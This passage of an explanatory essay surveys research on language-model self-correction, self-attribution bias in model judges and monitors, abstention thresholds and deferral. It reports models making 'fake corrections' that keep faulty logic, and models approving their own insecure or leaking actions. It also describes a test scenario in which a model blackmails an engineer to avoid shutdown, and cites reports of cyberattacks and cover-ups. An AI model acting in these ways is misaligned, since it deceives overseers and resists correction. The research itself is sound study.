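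Models recovered much less often from their own mistakes than from planted ones. Phan and colleagues found that they did so in at most 1.9% of all problems. Among only the GSM8K problems where the reasoning had gone wrong, the weakest of the R1 models recovered in about 11%. Models may recover more often from planted mistakes partly because those are simpler than natural ones, and partly because of what researchers call the self-correction blind spot, a tendency to miss mistakes in one's own work that one would correct in someone else's.

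Prompting can make a model check more. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that long additional context made models check themselves less, and that adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of their reasoning improved the answers of both models tested. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro gave their smallest model a similar cue on MATH-500, and accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. There were 50,574 changes from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. If the second attempt had been just another draw from the same distribution, these numbers should have been about equal, so the cue did help. But it also told the model to think "step by step", and a better-worded first prompt might have had some of the same effect. The model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones, so a model with the same rates would lose accuracy from the cue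 if it started much above 50%.

### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, claims that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but that the ones that remain may be the hardest to fix. Li tested three older models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K math problems. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest, got 94% right and then corrected 16.7% of its mistakes. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku got 66% and 70% right, and corrected 26.8% and 29.1% of theirs. Li's explanation is that weak models often make arithmetic errors, which a second look can catch, while strong models more often misread the problem or reason badly from the start.

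The idea is plausible, and *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) provides some support for it, reporting that mistakes in the first step do disproportionate damage in two families of reasoning models. Li's own evidence is thin, though. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 mistakes and corrected 5, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, which includes both of the other models' results. Li also had each model classify its own mistakes, and a model that has misunderstood a problem may misjudge how it went wrong. The models were also correcting different mistakes. A strong model's few failures will tend to be on the hardest problems, so a lower correction rate doesn't necessarily mean it is worse at correction.

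Stav and colleagues' figures don't settle whether stronger models are better or worse at correcting their own mistakes. Their strongest model, Gemini Pro, fixed 9% of its mistakes on open-ended reasoning questions, the lowest rate of the five models. But it fixed 25% on the multiple-choice version, a higher rate than three of the other four, and all of its mistakes on SAT. A better test would give weak and strong models the same wrong answers to correct, mixed with some right answers to see how many they change to wrong ones.

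### Correcting an answer and endorsing it

Nearly all these experiments score a revision by comparing the new answer with an answer key. A model therefore gets the same score whether it corrected a wrong answer because it found the mistake, because a second attempt happened to come out differently, or because the prompt hinted that the first answer was wrong. Zhang's five instructions suggest that hints matter a good deal, since they changed how often models switched their answers without adding any evidence about the passage.

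Some studies of what happens between the two answers show that a model can write as if it has accepted a criticism without acting on it. Jiang and colleagues inserted a warning that there was an error into a model's working. During the first solution, the model corrected the error 67% of the time. In later solutions, 64% of its responses were what they call fake corrections, in which it changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic. *Illusions of reflection* describes OpenAI's o4-mini fluently restating a rule against copying existing test questions while choosing one that the rule prohibited.

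Knowing the right answer may not help a model identify why it went wrong. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models their own faulty reasoning and the correct answer, then asked them to write a hint that would have helped without revealing the answer. The models used their hints to retry only the problems they had got wrong. Accuracy rose by just 4.4 points, even though retrying could not turn any right answers into wrong ones. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones might do better.

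Even a model that found every mistake for the right reason would only have shown that it can apply a standard set by someone else. The math problems in GSM8K don't require the model to judge whether they are worth solving. Constitutional AI comes closer to endorsement, because the model judges its answer against a principle about how to behave. But the developers choose the principle, and the model has no opportunity to reject it.

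Checking answers against a key can also miss endorsement, since people sometimes endorse wrong answers. To look for endorsement, experimenters would have to vary the standard as well as the answer. They could give the benefits assistant a sound rule in some files and, in others, a rule that defeats the purpose of the scheme, such as one that counts a refund of overpaid rent as income. They could then see whether it objects only to the bad rule, whether it identifies what is wrong with that rule, and whether it makes the same objection twenty files later without being asked.

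## Experiments that compare how models judge their own work and the same work by others

A model that leaves a mistake uncorrected may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. An experiment can separate these explanations by showing the model the same mistake in its own answer and in someone else's. If the model corrects the mistake only in the other person's answer, a lack of knowledge can't explain why it missed its own.

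The caseworker could try this by pasting the draft refusal into a new conversation and presenting it as a colleague's work. If the assistant then objected to how the draft treated the back pay, it must have known enough to object the first time. If it missed the problem again, he would learn less, because he couldn't tell whether the assistant lacked the knowledge or overlooked the problem.

### Planted mistakes

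Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran this experiment on 14 open-source non-reasoning models. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the answer given is 3. When the wrong answer was in the user's message, the model said it was incorrect and explained addition at some length. When Tsui instead put the same words at the start of the model's own reply and let it continue, the model added nothing. The full test included 286 similarly trivial questions and two larger sets of maths problems.

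Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the mistake is the model's own) / (accuracy when it is the user's),

where accuracy is the share of problems on which the model still reaches the right answer. For example, a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces scored 90.6% on the trivial questions when the mistake was the user's and 46.2% when it was the model's own. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 49%. The average for the 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Most reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

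A model can have a small blind spot and still be bad at correcting mistakes. Another Llama model scored 29.5% and 23.2% on the same two measures for one of the maths sets. Its blind spot was only 21%, but it got more than three-quarters of the problems wrong when the mistake was its own.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, nearly matching that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This is good evidence that the models already had the knowledge they needed. It is weaker evidence that "Wait" would help in ordinary use, because every problem in the benchmark contains a mistake, so there are no right answers for a model to change to wrong ones. The similar cue that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested also turned many right answers wrong.

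Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several common collections of example conversations, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while in two large collections of reasoning traces it contains 30 or more. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of those traces came from subjects other than maths, but the model improved on maths problems, so it had probably learned to check its work rather than learned more maths.

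Tsui also studied the activations of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Activations are the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes text. Tsui recorded them at the last token of each mistake and subtracted the average for mistakes in the user's message from the average for mistakes in the model's reply. The difference is a direction in the space of activations that marks conversational role. When Tsui shifted the activations towards the user's side, the models corrected more of the mistakes in their own replies. A shift of the same size in a random direction generally had little effect. With the strongest shift, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens the assistant's turn before its correction, as if its earlier words had become a message from the user. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

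Tsui's design can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of continuing an answer. When the mistake is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, but when the mistake is in its own reply, it is already partway through that reply. It might miss the mistake because it is continuing an answer, whoever wrote the beginning. For this reason, Tsui limits the conclusion to conversational role, which is not quite the same as authorship. A later theoretical paper, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), also makes continuation central, explaining the blind spot by how errors propagate from one step of generation to the next.

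Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share they had the knowledge to catch, since a model might have been able to recognise a mistake it missed both times. Even so, these figures are a better guide than the 64.5% figure to how much the caseworker could gain by presenting the assistant's draft as a colleague's.

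### Ratings of finished actions

Self-attribution bias is the tendency of a model to rate an action more favourably when it appears as the model's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested for it with finished actions. They asked ten models to rate computer code for correctness or risk, and to rate the risk of actions such as forwarding a confidential document. In the baseline condition, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" condition, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

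For code correctness, the researchers could compare the ratings of patches (proposed changes to a program) with the results of software tests. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC fell from 0.99 at baseline to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. The chance of ranking a failing patch above a passing one therefore rose from about 1 in 100 at baseline to about 11 in 100 in the same-turn condition.

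The bias mostly affected bad work. GPT-5 raised its ratings of its own patches more when they failed than when they passed. In another test, instructions hidden in the code files led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

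A developer could easily miss this bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own earlier replies, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. A company that tests its monitoring model on a fixed set of other models' mistakes might conclude that the monitor works well, then use it to check its own output, where it works less well. Khullar and colleagues even found that seven of the ten models judged harmfulness more severely on average when essays they had not written were presented as their own.

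Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce the bias. Tsui found that reasoning models have almost no blind spot, but on a different task. Training on reasoning traces gives a model practice at changing course before it has finished an answer. Here the model rates a finished patch, and its extra reasoning still starts from a conversation that presents the patch as its own. When longer reasoning did weaken the bias, Khullar and colleagues suspect that it made the exchange less like a model judging what it had just produced.

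### Why position matters more than "you wrote this"

Khullar and colleagues also kept the code in the user's message and changed only what the prompt said about its author. Telling a model that it had written the code, or that another model had, usually moved its average rating by no more than half a point out of ten. Ratings shifted more when the code appeared in the model's own turn.

One likely reason is that models learn to respond to text in the user's turn and to stay consistent with text in their own. Saying in the user's message who wrote the code doesn't change whose turn the code is in. Tsui's results support this explanation, since changing how a model represented conversational role changed whether it corrected mistakes.

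The bias was strongest when the model had produced the work itself and the work appeared in its own turn. Position alone can't explain the bias, because Claude Sonnet 4 showed little bias towards GPT-5's code in the same position. Nor can it be explained only by a model misunderstanding the task when writing a patch and again when rating it, because models rated their own patches accurately in new conversations. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way.

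Chae, Kim and colleagues found a clearer effect of labels in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). They had ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. Since the models wrote no text, a judge could not recognise its own writing style. The models then rated sets of ingredients on a seven-point scale, with each set labelled as either the judge's own or another language model's. Sets labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average, and those labelled as another model's scored about 4.5, regardless of whether the labels were true.

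The two studies' results are closer than they first appear, since a shift of 0.4 covers about 7% of a seven-point scale and half a point covers 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. There is also no right answer about which ingredients make the best story, so a judge has little besides the label to go on, whereas a failing patch contains a fault that the judge can find. It is therefore reasonable to expect labels to matter more for the tone of a refusal letter than for the sum in it.

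Telling a model "you wrote this" is the most direct way to give it the first-person knowledge in Sebastián's argument, but this label had only a weak effect on how models judged code. Putting the code in the model's own turn had a much larger effect. Self-attribution bias is therefore poor evidence that a model understands an action as its own in the way Marta had to understand that the neighbour was talking about her.

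### Self-preference in model judges

Developers often use language models to compare answers from several systems, and many studies report that these judges favour their own answers. This tendency, called self-preference, is harder to measure than self-attribution bias because the judge is comparing different pieces of work, and its own may be the best.

A judge that struggles with a hard question will sometimes prefer a bad answer, whichever model wrote it. To separate this from self-preference, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) takes questions on which the judge gave a worse answer than a competitor and measures how often the judge still prefers its own. It then replaces the judge's answer with a similarly poor one from an equally capable model and measures again. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference. Chae and colleagues cite an estimate that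 uncertainty about hard questions accounts for almost 90% of the self-preference that researchers have measured.

In Chae and colleagues' results without labels, Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets of ingredients an average of 4.88 and other models' sets 3.79. Nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best, so the gap may reflect their quality rather than strong self-preference. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the judges showed no overall preference for their own work.

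*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than a panel of outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer changed the effect by only about 8%, so hiding the authors' names would have helped little. Comparing rankings of the same answer deals with the objection about quality better than counting wins does, but it doesn't show whether the judge is biased or has different standards from the panel. A model that favours thorough answers will write them and rank them highly, but it will also rank thorough answers by others highly.

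### The comparison with human commitment bias

Khullar and colleagues compare self-attribution bias with two human tendencies. People put more into a failing course of action because they started it, and they remember their past choices as better than they were. In both cases, having done something affects how a person later judges it. The comparison makes the results easier to understand and correctly predicts that a model will be more lenient about its own failing patch than about another model's.

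The comparison with the caseworker is less convincing as an explanation of the bias. A caseworker who had written the refusal himself might defend it because a mistake would embarrass him, and he could be just as reluctant to admit it the next morning. But the assistant's bias largely goes away when someone pastes the letter into a new conversation. Tsui also explains the blind spot without such a motive. People prefer polished answers and usually remove their mistakes before anyone sees them, so the answers used to train models rarely show a writer stopping to correct something.

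When the assistant tells the caseworker that the refusal stands, it may seem to be keeping a commitment. Keshet and Fleig-Goldstein disagree about what a commitment is, but neither would accept a defence that depended on where the letter appeared in the conversation. A caseworker who had endorsed the refusal should give the same reasons for it if he found an identical letter in a colleague's file.

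### Whether good advice leads to good conduct

A model that judges other people's conduct well might still behave badly itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training Anthropic's Claude models to give good advice would also improve their own behavior. Their main tests put a model in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

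The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%. The researchers then tried conversations in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. These worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in them never faced the dilemma itself.

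The quality of the advice in the training examples mattered a great deal. Claude produced the examples by drafting a response and then rewriting it with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) in view. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases, hardly less often than before. Practice in advising other people was therefore not enough on its own to make the model behave well, and the reasons in the advice seem to account for much of the improvement.

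The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit, whereas training on dilemmas close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to the test can hide a problem by improving the model's test score while leaving its other behaviour mostly unchanged. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

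Other results suggest that what a model learns about good conduct can stay tied to a particular character. In one of the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference.

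Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is more pessimistic about alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December 2026, Lindsey says that this training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which the most obvious kind of training generalised poorly and the advice data was an exception. But Anthropic had applied Kutasov and colleagues' techniques to every new Claude model since Opus 4.5, and Lindsey still lists cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions among the recent behaviour of Claude and other AI systems. A score near zero on fictional dilemmas is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave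 elsewhere.

A direct test of the benefits assistant would use matched cases. In some, a caseworker would ask it whether a colleague should count a claimant's back pay, and in others it would process the same claim itself. If it gave the right advice but made the mistake when processing the claim, teaching it more about the rule would probably not help.

### Reviewing work in a new conversation

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving an action and the record of what led to it into a new context before asking a model to judge the action. Asking a follow-up question in the same conversation is simpler and can take less computation, because the system can reuse earlier work. At the benefits office, the new context would need the payslips and the income rule as well as the letter. Without them, a reviewer could check the letter's grammar but not whether the woman qualifies.

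Direct evidence is mixed on whether models find more mistakes when they review work in a new session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its complaints that are correct. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and its difference from the new session could easily be chance. Both found about 1.4 of the five errors on average, but the new session produced fewer false complaints, 3.1 per piece instead of 4.2.

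Song's test may understate the benefit, because the model was looking for errors someone else had planted in its work. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models judged mistakes they had made themselves. A better test would collect letters the assistant wrote, with and without errors, and compare reviews made in the original conversation with reviews made in a new one.

The office could also have a different model do the review. That would avoid self-attribution, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier studies in which judges favoured answers from models that were in their own family or functioned similarly. A reviewer from another developer is probably safer, although it could still misread the rule on back pay in the same way.

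## Theory and tests of when a model should abstain or hand a decision over

Even a reviewer from another developer would leave some files in doubt, so the office also needs a rule for when the assistant should decline to draft a letter. One way to get such a rule is to give each outcome a score. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining earns 0. If the assistant's chance of being right is p, answering is worth on average

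p − k(1 − p).

This is more than 0 only if

p > k/(1 + k).

If a wrong letter does three times as much harm as a right one does good, k is 3 and the threshold is 75%. An assistant that estimates its chance of being right at 60% should then abstain, because the expected value of answering is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6. If k were 1, the threshold would be 50% and the same assistant should answer.

The office could also set different penalties for different mistakes. A claimant might lose her home because of a wrong refusal, while the office can often recover money it paid out wrongly. With k set to 9 for refusals and 1 for approvals, the assistant would have to be 90% sure before refusing but only 50% sure before approving. Someone has to choose these numbers by judging how bad each mistake is, because measuring the assistant can't supply them. Whoever makes that judgement is responsible for some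 of the consequences.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

If k is 0, the threshold is also 0. A wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, so guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models work this way. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could mark it lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers choose models and training methods partly by their scores on such tests, so they end up favouring models that guess.

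In the first stage of training, a model can learn that obituaries give a date of birth, but it can't infer the date from patterns in the text for someone it has barely read about. Kalai and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that after this stage a model will make up facts of a given kind at a rate at least about equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training can teach it to say that it doesn't know, but a test with k at 0 penalises it for doing so.

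The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with k = 1, where each wrong answer subtracts one point, it scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

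When the researchers told GPT-5-mini always to guess, its accuracy rose by 5.8 points to 21.8%, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so abstaining was better unless the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a tenth of the reward for a right one.

Ordinary grading can also discourage developers from adopting a fix. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, although its score with the penalty k set to 1 rose from 43 to 52. They propose stating the penalty in the question. When they did this, answering twice improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried, including zero. At zero, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

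This explains why guessing improves scores, but not how much of models' guessing results from that incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy, so developers do not optimize only for accuracy. Still, the problem extends well beyond SimpleQA. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) rescored 12 existing tests to account for abstention, and on half of them, all six models scored below zero.

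### Confidence that can guide a decision

To apply the threshold, the assistant needs a usable estimate of p, which requires its confidence to be calibrated and also higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose the assistant is right on 90% of files and reports 90% confidence in every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the caseworker choose which files to check. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that got every question wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would also be perfectly calibrated.

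A model may have such a signal and still use it badly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, tended to abstain only once its confidence fell below about 39%. By the formula above, that is the right threshold if k is about 0.63, so Gemma behaved as if the penalty for a wrong answer were smaller than the reward for a right one. When the researchers stated a threshold, Gemma gave too little weight to its own confidence. Its confidence had to rise by about 1.5 points to offset a one-point rise in the threshold.

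### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether small open models abstain because of the confidence threshold in a prompt or because of the wording around it. The main experiment gave 500 short factual questions to 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told each model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%. On average, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%.

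Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered abstention when it should have increased it. The drop was 0.8 points with the added line and 5.5 points without it. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at a stricter one, but without the added line, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one model broke it on 40%.

Poor knowledge of their own accuracy does not fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and had it either give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better, but the threshold still made little difference when they had to judge their own answers without being told the probability.

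Leading models seem to do somewhat better. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the penalty rose. But all four scored below zero with k at 3 and at 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Training can at least help with how often a model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training cut wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. Teaching a model to follow any threshold it is given looks harder. Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at a 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but more than 93% after Moon added "Keep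 your reply to a few words" to the prompt.

The surrounding software could apply the threshold instead, much as Zhang's gates control when a model should revise. Moon had each model answer every question and then, in a new conversation, judge whether the answer was correct. A program used questions with known answers to convert that judgement into a probability, and released the answer only if the probability passed the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, it released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. Models following the "I abstain" instruction answered 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. With k at 1, the program scored about 18 points per 100 questions and the instruction about 5.

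But the program needed suitable questions to learn from. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another at a threshold of 75%, it did worse than if it had answered nothing. The benefits office would therefore need to fit such a program on its own past files, and probably refit it when the rules or the assistant changed.

### The cost of declining too often

OLMo 3's results also show how many correct answers a cautious model can withhold. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%, it declined 483 of the 500 questions. When Moon had it answer them anyway, it got 32% right, or about 155 questions. Answering all 483 would still have been a mistake with k at 1, because about two-thirds of the answers were wrong, but the model failed to pick out the questions it could get right.

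Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, measures this trade-off in current models. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so k is 1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly.

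Gemini's figures take one more step to work out. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions a model fails to get right on which it gives a wrong answer, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11%. If it got a share c right, then c − 0.11(1 − c) = 0.54, which makes c about 59% and its wrong answers about 4.6%. The same answers can then be scored with other penalties:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if k = 0 | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 3 |
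|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 4.6% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 does better than Gemini only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the reward for a right one. It may well be the better choice for someone collecting ideas to check later. Gemini seems better for an office sending out refusals, though Fable 5.1 might abstain more if its instructions stated a high penalty.

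A low hallucination rate is not enough to recommend a model, because a model that answered nothing would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score was not among the top three. It must therefore have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It is unclear how many of the remaining questions it could have answered correctly.

Developers' own figures should also be read with care. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI had changed this to 2% by that evening and lowered the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance.

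The simple rule also assumes that abstaining does no harm, which is rarely true at a benefits office. If leaving the file undecided does harm d, because the woman's rent is due on Friday, the assistant should answer when p is above (k − d)/(1 + k). With k at 3 and d at 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. But if a colleague can decide the file the same afternoon, d may be close to zero.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

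A model can also decide whether to keep an answer after giving it. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 questions and problems from six areas, including learning, attention and social understanding. In five of the areas, each model had to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. The main measure is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones, so a model that kept or withdrew every answer would score 0.

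Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average difference, at 39.4 points. Five models, four of them Gemini, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 got every answer right in four of the areas but still withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers. Cacioli suggests that its long reasoning raises enough doubts to make it cautious about everything, though another reasoning model kept nearly all its answers.

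Cacioli also reports that accuracy and the ability to spot errors were roughly inversely related. GLM-5, the most accurate model apart from R1, came only ninth at withdrawing wrong answers rather than correct ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came thirteenth for accuracy and second for this selectivity. This ranking may not be very stable, because GLM-5 got about 96% of the 116 social questions right, so its withdrawal rate for wrong answers there depends on only about five mistakes.

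In the sixth area, models had to choose a strategy before answering. A right answer without help earned full credit, a right answer after a hint earned half, and declining earned a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that it monitors its answers well but does not adjust its strategy. The scoring suggests a simpler explanation. A hint limited the score to half a point, so answering directly was the best choice whenever the model was more than 50% sure. Sonnet's average score was 0.91, so it was right about nine times in ten and had no reason to ask for a hint or decline on most questions.

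### Learning to defer

Whether an assistant should hand a decision to a person depends on how well each of them would do. Researchers who study "learning to defer" try to train systems to make this comparison case by case. The system should pass a case on when the person's expected error is lower than its own, after allowing for the time it takes the person. This can give a very different result from passing on every case that is hard for the system.

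Suppose the benefits office has 300 files of three types, and would make these mistakes on them:

| Type of file | Number | Mistakes by the assistant | Mistakes by the caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular payments | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Missing payslips | 100 | 30 | 40 |
| Local housing schemes | 100 | 8 | 2 |

If the assistant handles every file, it makes 58 mistakes. If the caseworker has time for 100 files and takes the type the assistant gets wrong most often, those with missing payslips, the total rises to 68. If he takes the irregular payments instead, the total falls to 43. With time for 100 more, he should take the local housing schemes, which lowers the total to 37 even though the assistant is right on 92% of them. Neither the caseworker nor the assistant does well without payslips, so it may be best to ask the claimant for copies.

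To learn when to hand a decision over, a system needs records of how the caseworker decides as well as records of its own performance. The caseworker's records can go out of date, since someone who makes five mistakes per 100 files on a quiet day may make twenty per 100 when he has forty files to finish by evening. How well people catch a system's errors in practice is a separate empirical question, but the office should not assume that a file will be decided correctly because a person handles it.

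### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; later at the International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) tested a simple version of this choice. In the Delegate Game, a model can either answer a hard question or pass it to a teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt includes the teammate's results on earlier questions. Since the model knows only the teammate's general record, its best strategy is to delegate whenever its own chance of being right is lower than the teammate's average.

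Ackerman took the idea from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can skip a trial they find difficult. Language models can describe their confidence, but they have been trained on so many descriptions of doubt that they can produce a convincing one whether or not it matches anything inside them. The game therefore tests whether a model delegates the right questions, rather than relying on what it says about its confidence.

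Ackerman first had each model answer all the questions without a teammate, to find out which were hard for it. He then measured how closely delegation matched these results, adjusting for clues such as the subject and length of the question. A correlation of 0 would mean no match, and 1 would mean a perfect match. Many models did better than chance, and newer ones tended to do better, but the highest correlation was about 0.3. On a more sensitive measure, which used the probabilities that some models assign to each possible answer, the best model reached nearly 0.5.

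Even these models rarely made good use of a teammate. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team do better than the stronger member would have done alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets. In most other cases, the team got fewer questions right than its stronger member would have alone.

Some of the errors came from a general bias toward either answering or delegating. OpenAI's models usually answered too many questions themselves, GPT-5 most of all. An interim report from the same project, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much. Models also relied on misleading clues. Several delegated more when a question called for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. An assistant like this at the benefits office might hand over every file with a long list of figures and keep the short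 letter that misstates the rule.

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can tell what answer it would give. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its earlier answer. The prompt states, truthfully or not, that the earlier answer was wrong, and asks the model to choose a different one. To do this reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said.

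Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. To control for this, Ackerman also told models that their response had been "lost in transmission", and counted only the extra changes in the main game, where models were told they had been wrong. Many recent models did change their answers more often in the main game, but even the best changed only about half as often as they should have.

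A model could also succeed by choosing at random, picking implausible answers or behaving more erratically. Ackerman checked for all three, and only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both sets of questions that none of the three could explain. Other models did best in the Delegate Game, so predicting whether its answer will be right may be a different skill for a model from predicting what that answer will be.

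The newest models in either game date from August 2025, and today's may well do better. Outside clues are also hard to rule out completely. A model might delegate chemistry questions because it learned in training that models like it are bad at chemistry. This would hardly matter to the office, as long as the assistant passed on the right files. It matters more for whether a model can examine its own judgement, because a colleague who knew the model's record could also predict that it would do badly on those questions.

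### The off-switch game

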